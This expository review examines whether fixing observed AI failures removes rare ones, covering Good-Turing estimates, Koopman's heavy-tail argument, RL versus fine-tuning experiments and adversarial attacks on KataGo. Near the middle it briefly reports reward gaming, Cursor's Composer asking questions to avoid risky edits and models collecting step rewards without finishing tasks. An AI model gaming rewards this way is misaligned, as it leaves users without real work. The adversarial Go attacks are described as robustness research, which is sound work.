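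The scattered system would have about 999 types that appeared once, so the estimate would be about 1 in 1,000, which is correct. With families of 1,000 types, about 368 families would appear once, and the estimate would be 3.7 in 10,000. In the concentrated system, usually no type would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be zero, which is slightly too low but good enough for most decisions.

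*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case average squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For a million uses, the typical error could be up to about 0.0008, almost as large as the failure rate in the example. In the scattered system, the typical error would be much smaller than this worst case, about 0.00003.

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator has a small percentage error for every possible distribution. The concentrated system is a simple example. The Good-Turing estimate works best for distributions with a great many rare types, which is where a developer most needs it. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports that its accuracy for these distributions is close to the best achievable.

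In practice, it is hard to decide which failures count as the same type. If a developer filed 1,000 different mistakes under "bad reasoning about errands", the log would contain no type seen only once, and the estimate would be zero even if each fix corrected a single question. The categories have to match what a fix corrects, which the developer doesn't know before testing the fix.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test query produces a particular unwanted behaviour, such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. They use the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more queries. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries. But the developer must name the behaviour in advance, while the Good-Turing estimate includes failures nobody has thought of.

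### Koopman's argument about rare road events

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on driverless-car safety, applies the same reasoning to road testing in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing will turn up each kind about ten times. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the same test will turn up only 1 percent of them. Fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

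Koopman suspects that real roads resemble the second case, with what he calls a heavy tail, a huge number of events that are each rare but together add up to a substantial risk. On a 2018 slide, he put a question mark after the phrase. In the abstract of his position paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he also treats a heavy tail as a possibility, and writes that it could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures as they occur.

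Koopman's best reason for expecting a heavy tail is that ordinary things combine in unusual ways. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign. A car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding a similar sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain this combination. Twenty such yes-or-no details can combine in more than a million ways.

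This shows that situations have a heavy tail, which doesn't necessarily mean that failures do. If a car's software learns that a hand-held pole means a temporary sign, it may respond correctly in thousands of combinations it has never encountered. Koopman accepts in a 2018 abstract that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help, so the dispute is over how much.

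Koopman now thinks it will take at least a decade to catch enough rare cases, if anyone can do it at all. He argues that the industry has already conceded the point by having remote staff help cars in confusing situations. Employing such staff is consistent with a heavy tail, but a company with a modest number of unsolved cases might do it too.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the developer recognises only one occurrence in ten, a million uses reduce the failure rate only as much as 100,000 would with full detection. The concentrated system would then end up with a failure rate of 3.7 in 10,000, about 8,000 times the earlier figure. This is a serious problem for chat assistants, because users often can't tell that a confident answer is wrong.

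It also assumes that every fix works. If retraining left a tenth of the cases in the concentrated system uncorrected, the remaining rate would be about 1 in 10,000, and unseen types would account for very little of it. Koopman doubts that fixes are reliable in driverless cars that use one large network to turn camera images into driving decisions. He speculates that working out which training data will change an unwanted behavior can be hard.

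The estimates also assume that fixes break nothing else. Suppose instead that each fix causes one regression that comes up once in 10 million uses. In the concentrated system, 100 fixes would add failures at a rate of 1 in 100,000, more than 200 times the unseen failure rate, but the product would still be far better than before. In the scattered system, the 1,000 fixes would remove failures at a rate of 1 in a million and add them at a rate of 1 in 10,000, so the developer would have done better to leave the model alone.

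Finally, the formula treats uses as independent and the probabilities as constant. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that some failures are neither random nor independent. A million trips in a dry summer provide much less information about floods than a million trips spread over several years. The probabilities also change when the product or the world changes. Koopman (2025) warned in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that every software update could invalidate earlier driving experience. A developer who retrains every week may therefore never have a million uses of the same system from which to estimate the probabilities.

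### Why a model may have to memorise rare examples

A failure that appears once poses a different problem, because the developer can't tell whether it will ever matter again. Vitaly Feldman, a computer scientist then at Google, studied what a learning algorithm should do with such examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats the data as a mixture of groups, such as photographs of different bird species from different angles. He measures how far an algorithm memorises the label of example $i$ by comparing how often it gets that label right after training with the example and without it:

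$$m_i = P(\text{correct label} \mid \text{example } i \text{ included}) - P(\text{correct label} \mid \text{example } i \text{ left out})$$

If the model labels the example correctly 90 percent of the time when trained on it and 20 percent of the time when not, the value is 0.7. Feldman suggests counting an example as memorised if its value is above a threshold such as 0.5.

His main theorem gives the cost of getting these examples wrong. In the simplest case:

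$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} \;+\; \tau_1 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{once-seen training examples the model gets wrong}]$$

The factor $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a group, given that exactly one of $n$ examples comes from it. If the dataset has 50,000 examples and the $i$-th most common of 50,000 groups has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$ and about 17 percent of the examples are the only one from their group. An algorithm that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible one, which is around 15 percent when there are ten equally common classes.

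Some of these examples come from groups with a frequency of about $1/n$, and learning them improves later predictions, while others come from groups so rare that learning them is practically useless. A single example doesn't show which kind of group it came from, so an algorithm has to memorise both kinds to avoid missing the useful ones. Developers face the same choice when they retrain a model. A failure reported once in a million uses may recur every million uses or every billion, which would make one fix a thousand times as useful as the other. The developer has reason to fix both, as long as regressions don't do more harm than the fixes do good on average.

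Feldman assumes that what a model learns from one example usually carries over to others in the same group, so memorising a label can still help with new inputs. The theorem matters most when a model generalises so poorly between groups that it can't work out one group's label from the rest of the data. It doesn't establish how poorly any particular model generalises in this way.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that tests on images and text support the theory, but that it is unclear how far the formal results apply to more typical datasets. Both the theorem and these tests concern classification, where each input has a label, so applying them to a chat assistant's open-ended answers is an extrapolation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory in a more hopeful direction,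 proposing that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of their features. If that holds for large models, learning individual rare cases could reduce the problem of combinations that worries Koopman.

### Marcus's argument that neural networks generalise by similarity

Gary Marcus expects fixes to have a narrow reach. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he argues that neural networks handle a new input by its resemblance to training examples, so they become unreliable when nothing in the training data is close enough. He cites a crash involving an overturned double trailer and quotes Koopman's explanation that the system had no training pictures of a trailer in that position and couldn't identify it. A person would have seen that something big was in the way.

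Marcus wants a system to learn the rule that a car shouldn't run into large objects, whatever they look like. In terms of the earlier calculation, that rule would cover a very large family of failures, while training on pictures of the overturned trailer might cover only similar pictures.

The English past tense is an older example, from Marcus's work with the psychologist Steven Pinker. People have to learn irregular verbs such as "sing" and "think" from examples, and similar verbs often behave alike. Regular verbs follow a rule that also works on new words. When Pinker writes that Yeltsin "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev, readers accept the ending at once, although the verb is unlike any they know. Marcus and Pinker concluded that people use similarity for irregular verbs and a rule for regular ones, and Marcus thinks AI needs both.

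An experiment described in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) makes the mechanism clearer. Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which always end in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly, but when given 1111 it typically produced 1110, because the last digit had been 0 in every training example. A person would apply what they had learned about the other digits to the last one. The experiment dates from 1998, and the network was tiny compared with a modern language model.

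Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites a February 2026 Tufts University paper that tested robot-control models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack one piece at a time. A system that combined a neural network with a planning program solved the three-block version 95 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the better of two purely neural models. It also solved the four-block version, which it hadn't encountered in training, in 78 percent of trials, while neither neural model could complete it.

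This is evidence that explicit planning helps on a puzzle with fixed rules. It doesn't show that a symbolic system could recognise an overturned trailer, and it doesn't cover the strongest language models, whose results on unfamiliar games are the main reply to Marcus.

### The reply from ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which studies how well AI systems handle new tasks. The games have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a level is the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the system takes, squared. A system that takes ten times as many actions as a person scores 1 percent. When the games came out in March 2026, people could solve all 135, and every leading AI model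 scored below 1 percent.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's private set of games with standard software that let it carry its own notes forward, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9 percent and needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. In its notes, Astra recorded each game's objects and rules in a compact notation resembling algebra. This is striking because Marcus thinks neural networks have no good way to acquire abstract rules.

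These results count heavily against any claim that neural networks fail whenever a task is new. Marcus can answer that the games weren't far enough from the training data. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) gives this some support, since it found that people and language models both used analogies with familiar concepts to work out some of the rules. But if people also rely on familiar concepts, this doesn't distinguish them from the models. Marcus could also give the same answer after any success, so to test his claim properly, researchers would need to decide how unfamiliar a task is before they see the result.

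Another concern, raised in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), is that recent models may have seen the 25 public games during training. This applies less to Astra's main scores, which come from the non-public games, although its developers could have trained it on similar puzzles.

Even a nearly perfect average score doesn't show how many failures a round of fixes will remove. The concentrated and scattered systems would both score 99.9 percent on a test that sampled ordinary use, yet 100 fixes would eliminate almost all of the concentrated system's failures, while 1,000 would hardly reduce the scattered system's. An average also can't show which cases a new version fails that the previous one handled. Claude Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8 to 30.2 percent in July 2026, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable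 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on one game in Witness, a private set of puzzle games. That game combined rules in a less familiar way.

Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, said the pattern was consistent with training on similar puzzles. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the poor result could be an isolated regression, and noted that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower overall score. Even if Kamradt is right, a large average gain can hide losses on particular tasks. Before Astra's results, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks doesn't establish reliability elsewhere.

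The games also test something different from retraining, because Astra worked out new rules while its weights stayed fixed. That ability may reduce the number of failures, but the results don't show how far the effects spread when a developer trains the model on one failure. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Why reinforcement learning can miss the correct answer

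Even when the developer has collected a failure, reinforcement learning may be unable to correct it, because it can only reinforce answers the model produces. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.001, the chance that 16 attempts all miss it is

$$(1-0.001)^{16} \approx 0.984$$

GRPO, the method Meta uses, usually weights attempt $j$, which earns reward $r_j$, by $A_j = (r_j - \bar r)/s$, where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all 16 attempts in a group score zero, $r_j - \bar r$ is zero for each of them and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, only about one group in 63 contains a correct answer. That answer gets a large weight, with $A_j$ of about 3.9, but the developer needs roughly 690 attempts for an even chance of seeing a correct answer and 3,000 for a 95 percent chance.

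Sampling enough responses to find rare failures directly is sometimes practical. To study rare unwanted outputs, *PosteriorBench* (2026) sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all. But the model was small, and the outputs, such as a swear word or a Chinese character, were easy to detect automatically. A billion attempts at a long programming task would cost far more.

Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations avoids the search altogether. To compare it with reinforcement learning in a simple case, suppose a single adjustable number $z$ sets the probability of the correct answer, so that $p = \sigma(z)$, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Reinforcement learning changes $z$ in proportion to the slope of the average reward, while supervised fine-tuning uses the slope of $\log p$:

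$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\log p}{dz} = 1-p$$

When $p$ is 0.001, the push from the demonstration is 1,000 times stronger. But somebody has to know the right answer to demonstrate it, and the model may learn that particular answer without learning how to reach it.

Easier intermediate tasks can help reinforcement learning find correct answers that the model would otherwise rarely produce. Suppose a task has three steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time, so it completes the whole task once in 1,000 attempts. If the developer supplies the first two steps and asks only for the third, the model has an 81 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. Once the model has learned the third step, the developer can supply only the first step, and eventually none.

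Denser rewards keep the original task but score each step separately. The model then has the same 81 percent chance of earning a reward for the first step, even if it never finishes the task. The hints that Cursor inserts where its coding model, Composer, makes a mistake serve a similar purpose. But a model may learn to collect points for the steps without completing the task, much as Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

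All of these remedies require the developer to have found the failure. But training on other prompts can, as a side effect, help reinforcement learning get started. If training on related problems raised the probability of a correct answer from 0.1 to 5 percent, the chance that all 16 attempts fail would fall from 98.4 to 44 percent.

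## Experiments comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar cases

A developer who finds a new failure can show the model good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) or let it try and reward the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning, or RL). For rare cases, the most important difference between the methods is how well their training carries over to cases it did not include. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) reported in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that this difference was very large.

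### A card game and a walk through New York

Chu and colleagues trained a model on one version of a rule and tested it on another. In their card game, the model got four playing cards and had to write an equation that used each card's number once and equaled 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of them.

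In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets and chooses an action at each step. During training it gave compass directions such as "northeast", and in the test it had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks had a text-only version and a version with images. Two further tests used the versions with images and kept the rules the same, but changed the cards from black suits to red, or the streets from New York to cities around the world.

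All the main runs used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to answer in the right format, then trained the resulting model with either more fine-tuning on expert answers or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program checked and scored each answer and reported errors, and the model could try again. For example, a correct equation earned 5 points, while a legal equation with the wrong total lost 1.

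The comparison gave both methods the same amount of computing. For a model with $N$ weights, Chu and colleagues estimated the number of operations as

$$X_{\text{SFT}} = 6N(D_{\text{init}} + D_{\text{SFT}}), \qquad X_{\text{RL}} = 6N(D_{\text{init}} + D_{\text{RL}}) + 2N\lambda D_{\text{RL}}$$

Here $D_{\text{init}}$ is the number of tokens in the shared first stage, and $D_{\text{SFT}}$ and $D_{\text{RL}}$ are the numbers in the second stage for each method. The extra term covers generating the answers that the model learns from. With $\lambda = 6$, the paper's estimate for the card game, each token of reinforcement learning takes $18N$ operations instead of $6N$, so supervised fine-tuning gets about three times as many tokens for the same amount of computation.

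| Test (percent correct) | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

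Reinforcement learning raised every score and fine-tuning lowered every score, by widely varying amounts. With the new card values, reinforcement learning still failed on 85 percent of hands. The scores for new directions measure accuracy on single steps, not whole routes. If errors were independent, the 91.8 percent accuracy reached with reinforcement learning would mean finishing a ten-step route without a mistake 43 percent of the time, up from 12 percent for the starting model. With images, neither method completed more than 1 percent of routes under the new directions. The result for new cities is impressive but rests on only 18 routes, of which the starting model completed 3, the model trained with reinforcement learning 14 and the fine-tuned model 2.

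The starting model could already handle the new directions 80.8 percent of the time, so it lost nearly all of that ability when further supervised fine-tuning brought the figure down to 1.3 percent. Only the 11-point rise under reinforcement learning shows that training on one rule helped with another. Most of the well-known gap between 91.8 and 1.3 percent therefore comes from the loss under supervised fine-tuning rather than from generalisation under reinforcement learning.

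"Unfamiliar" also has a narrow meaning here. The experimenters changed one rule in a planned way and stated the new rule in the prompt, so the model only had to read that a jack was worth 11 and act on it. The car-wash question is harder in this respect because the model has to infer that the car must come along.

Reinforcement learning failed to improve the model in every run where Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, because the model's responses were long and unfocused and the checker couldn't find an answer to score. It also couldn't restore a model's performance after fine-tuning had reduced its accuracy on the new directions to below 1 percent.

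Reinforcement learning also helped more when the model could retry. With the same computing budget, it raised the score on new card values by 0.48 points with one check per hand and by 5.99 points with ten. The expert examples for fine-tuning contained no failed attempts, which might have put that method at a disadvantage. But when Chu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on examples with errors and checker messages, performance on the new rule still got worse.

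### What happens when the examples change

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of this damage to the prompts. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their training examples named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts gave the moves new names, such as numbers or arbitrary symbols.

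A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B solved 98 percent of puzzles in their original form but none when the moves were renamed. Lin and colleagues then built a test whose prompt called for numbers but whose scoring accepted only the original words for the moves, and the model scored 93 percent. It could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the instruction. The instruction had been identical in every training example, so the model could learn to answer correctly without using it.

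They tried two changes to the examples. One varied the prompts by giving each Sokoban example four random words for the moves and by using several sets of card values. The other added worked reasoning before each answer. The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-7B solved.

| Training | Sokoban, original | Sokoban, random symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, original | Cards, all face cards 5 | Cards, values 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
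|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| With varied prompts | 91 | 84 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| With worked reasoning | 100 | 22 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| With both | 100 | 100 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 55 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

With both changes, fine-tuning outperformed reinforcement learning on every test in the table. Results were similar for the other model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, except that reinforcement learning did better with five cards, at 37 percent against 23 percent for fine-tuning. In Sokoban, though, Llama's reinforcement learning run was a weak baseline, solving only 43 percent of the puzzles in their original form.

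Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts effectively resolve the failures Chu and colleagues had found. Their own results support this for renamed moves and for face cards worth 5 or 7. But when face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, the change tested in the original experiment, varied prompts raised the score only from 6 to 7 percent. Those hands require arithmetic with larger numbers as well as attention to the instruction, and nearly all the improvement on them came from worked reasoning.

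The reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Lin and colleagues sampled 16 of its answers to each prompt and kept the correct ones. So reinforcement learning may have helped find the method that fine-tuning then passed on. A developer could still use this recipe, but the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning works without reinforcement learning. They also chose the saved version of each method with the highest average score across the tests, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

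A developer must suspect which part of a prompt will change in order to vary it usefully. Training on random names for moves teaches the model to read the names of moves, but there is no obvious reason it would teach the model to notice an unstated condition in a question about errands.

### How many solutions the examples contain

Another objection is that the usual comparison gives reinforcement learning more to learn from. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on twelve other sets of questions, including ones on science, planning and healthcare. Reinforcement learning, which used eight attempts at each problem, raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

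Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did less well. Solutions from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, brought the average to 34.9. Solutions from the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning brought it to 38.7, and a mixture of the two, with 30 percent from the larger model, brought it to 40.1. Hou and colleagues suggest that a model learns better from answers close to what it would have written itself, as long as there is some variety.

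Hou and colleagues then matched the total number of attempts, at about 138,000, by fine-tuning on 39,623 correct solutions and 98,641 wrong ones, which may still contain useful steps. Fine-tuning on solutions from the reinforcement-trained model now scored 43.7, practically the same as reinforcement learning, and a mixture with 10 percent from the larger model scored 44.4. They call the mixture better than reinforcement learning, but the results support a tie. The mixture's lead of 0.6 points is about as large as its standard error, and they trained each model only once. On a second base model, the best mixture led by 0.1 points.

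Training repeatedly on a smaller set of solutions, with the same total computation, gave worse results, so the number of distinct solutions seems to matter. But the scores may partly reflect answer format rather than reasoning. In the comparison with one solution per problem, two related multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, account for almost three quarters of the gap between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the larger model's solutions, the model scored 1.1 percent on MMLU-Pro. Guessing among the test's ten options would give about 10 percent, so the model was probably not giving its answers in a form the grader accepted.

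To find out what the additional solutions contribute, Hou and colleagues had a language model label each solution's method. It found 138 methods, such as parity arguments and generating functions, many of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on other questions. In a more direct test, the researchers removed solutions that used rare methods from the training data. On MMLU-Pro, models trained on the reduced data gave 40 correct answers that used such a method, compared with 108 for models trained on the ordinary data. This is good evidence that rare examples influence what a model tries later. It doesn't show how much rare examples raise the model's overall accuracy, because the counts cover only answers that used rare methods.

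Hou and colleagues also prove a theorem about a much simpler model. Each question has $K$ correct answers, each with its own method, and the training prompt contains clues to all of them. One method dominates the example answers. The test prompt then contains the clue to a single method, so only that one works. If $p$ is the share of the example answers that use it, then for large $K$

$$\text{failure rate after fine-tuning is}\;\begin{cases}\text{at most of order } K^{-3} & \text{if } p \ge 1/\log K\\[2pt] \text{at least } 1/2 & \text{if } p \le 1/K\end{cases}$$

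After reinforcement learning, the failure rate is at most of order $K^{-3}$ for every method, however rare it was in the examples.

The proof uses a network with one attention layer (the part of a language model that decides which words to draw on) and a single training step. The network already maps each clue to its answer and has to learn only which words to draw on. The clues have nothing in common, so learning about one can't carry over to another through similarity. Most importantly, reinforcement learning in the theorem uses the exact average reward over all possible answers, so it never has to find a rare correct answer by sampling, which is the main obstacle in practice.

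The theorem also fits the experiments less closely than Hou and colleagues suggest. Its condition is about a method's share of the examples, and shares add up to one, so with 1,000 methods, no more than six could reach the threshold of $1/\log K$. Collecting eight times as many solutions from the same source makes a rare method appear about eight times as often but leaves its share roughly the same. The theorem illustrates why neglected methods can be a weakness of fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain why more data helped.

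### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more dependable at things it could already do, it will spread a fix to cases within the model's reach and leave the others alone. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@$k$, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability $p$,

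$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a probability $p = 0.05$ of answering correctly on each attempt, its pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 independent attempts is correct, is 81 percent. Training that raises $p$ to 0.5 makes a single attempt ten times as likely to succeed but raises pass@32 only from 81 to nearly 100 percent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the solutions of reinforcement-trained models already lay within the range of what the original models produced. Six popular training algorithms performed similarly, and the set of problems the model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Distillation, which is fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, could add new ways of reasoning.

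Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time. If training raises one to 90 percent and lowers the other to zero, the average success rate rises from 10 to 45 percent, but pass@32, the expected share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, falls from 97 to 50 percent.

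Some of the replies concern the measure, pass@$k$, which may overstate what the original model could do because a model given enough attempts can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. According to Hou and colleagues, Wen and colleagues also checked the intermediate steps and found that reinforcement learning did extend the model's reasoning ability. Other replies concern the training. Liu and colleagues found that much longer training uncovered strategies that the original model couldn't reach. *Where RL Breaks* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) as further evidence that training can move the limit, in this case by starting with easier problems.

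These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Hou and colleagues describe work by Sun and colleagues in which reinforcement-trained models could recombine skills they had learned but remained weak on tasks that needed a fundamentally different approach. Wang and Chen report that researchers on both sides find that reinforcement learning builds on skills the original model already has. A new combination of old skills is a new ability in the ordinary sense, and fixing many rare failures, such as the car-wash mistake, seems to require only that. But ordinary, short training runs apparently don't produce such combinations reliably.

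### Finding the places where reinforcement learning fails

Wang and Chen asked what is missing when a model still fails after reinforcement learning. They collected short phrases from its written reasoning and calculated how often the answers containing each phrase were correct. In OLMo2-1B, a small model trained on school maths problems, answers that included "Let's recheck" were right 5.6 percent of the time. In stronger models working on harder questions, the phrases linked to wrong answers named specific operations. Qwen3-4B wrote "the inverse of A" in 56 answers late in training, and all 56 were wrong.

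The phrases mark points from which the model rarely recovers, though they don't cause the failures. Reinforcement learning did little to remove these points. Over 210 training steps, OLMo2-1B's accuracy rose from 0.2 to 47 percent, partly because it learned to present its answers correctly, but the share of attempts that reached a marked point stayed between 5 and 7 percent. For 46 percent of the affected questions, another of the five attempts was correct, so the model could often solve the problem by a different route but hadn't learned to recover from a bad one.

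Wang and Chen tried to fix this with more pre-training. They searched a large collection of pre-training text for the warning phrases and trained the original model on 35 million tokens of passages surrounding the matches. Then they repeated the reinforcement learning. A control run used the same amount of text retrieved with neutral phrases such as "step 1".

The targeted text beat the control in 10 of 11 comparisons, but the gains were small. In the most carefully repeated comparison, with three runs for each condition, accuracy was 38.2 percent with targeted text, 36.2 percent with the control and 37.4 percent with no extra text. More than half of the two-point advantage arose because the control lowered accuracy, and results varied by about one point between runs. When Wang and Chen added the targeted text to the finished OLMo2-1B and trained it on a mixture of tasks, it scored 51.5 percent,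 compared with 52.6 percent with no extra text. More text didn't help either. With a billion tokens, Qwen3-4B's average before reinforcement learning fell from 37.5 to 18.8 percent.

The repair worked better for missing operations than for bad habits. Answers containing "the inverse of A" went from 0 to 49.9 percent correct, while those containing "Let's recheck" went only from 5.6 to 6.3 percent. Some of the first improvement may come from easier questions, because the phrase appeared about 40 times as often after the repair, probably in answers to many easier problems. For OLMo2-1B, the control text also raised the success rate from the marked points by a similar amount. Wang and Chen accept that the diagnosed failures can't account for all of the gain.

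Their tests also bear on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. Qwen3-1.7B solved 456 of 500 maths problems at least once in 32 attempts before reinforcement learning, 453 afterwards, and 461 with the targeted text. The differences are too small to prove much, but they are consistent with Yue and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning mainly improved the first attempt.

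The warning phrases are useful for grouping failures by a likely common cause, which developers otherwise do by hand or with a second model. But Wang and Chen considered only phrases that occurred in at least one answer in 1,000. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations would have no such phrase unless it shared one with more common failures.

### Choosing a method for a new failure

These experiments give a developer little reason to prefer one method in every case. The developer can start by running the failing prompt a few dozen times. If some answers are right, and a program or a person can tell which, reinforcement learning can reward those answers. It is also less likely than supervised fine-tuning to disturb the model's other abilities, as several studies reviewed by Lin and colleagues found. If every answer is wrong, the developer needs demonstrations or easier intermediate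 tasks.

Demonstrations should include the reasoning, offer several different solutions, and vary the details the lesson shouldn't depend on. For the car wash, that would mean varying the errand, distance and wording, and including some errands that don't need the car. The results of Lin and Hou and their colleagues also suggest using reinforcement learning to find good solutions with one model, then fine-tuning another model on them. With any of these methods, the developer should test the model on changed versions of the task, because a fine-tuned model can score 98 percent on the familiar version of a puzzle and zero on the same puzzle with renamed moves.

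The advice is less certain for tasks without a single checkable answer. No program can confirm that a reply to somebody in distress was right, so the reward would be less reliable. Chu, Lin, Hou and their colleagues also trained fairly small models, with at most about 11 billion weights, and larger ones may generalise differently.

The experiments also start with far more data than a new failure usually provides. Lin and colleagues used 3,981 examples of Sokoban moves, and Hou and colleagues used thousands of maths problems. A developer who receives one complaint about a car wash has only one example and must guess which other questions belong with it before using either method to teach the model anything broader.

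## Experiments that test repaired models on new failures

Several research teams have found a weakness in a model, trained the model to overcome it and then tested it on new cases. Some cases were unused questions from a familiar collection, and others came from an opponent that the researchers had trained to defeat the repaired model.

### Go programs that lost to strange play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that is far stronger than any human, learned the game through reinforcement learning, mostly by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, and more visits make the program harder to beat.

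Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without searching, and training it took only 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the same opponent lost all 1,000 games.

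That rule completely fixed one type of failure without changing the weights. When Wang and colleagues trained a new opponent against the patched program, the opponent found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. Human amateurs could beat this opponent, but it won 95.7 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. One of the researchers learned the ring attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time. People had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting either weakness.

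In December 2022, the KataGo team began running 0.08 percent of the program's training games from positions with a ring attack under way. In May 2023, the original ring opponent won none of 50 games against the retrained program, which searched at 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the program at 4,096 visits per move. Since more search makes KataGo stronger, the comparison probably understates how much strength the opponent recovered.

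### Three attempts at a broader defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether more thorough repairs would hold. They began with later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much training on ring positions. They also put the program through nine rounds of attack and repair. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18 percent of its games against the latest opponent, then trained a new opponent against the updated KataGo.

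The third defence was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. KataGo's network combines information from neighbouring points, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. The new program tested whether the network design caused the weakness, though it wasn't a retrained KataGo.

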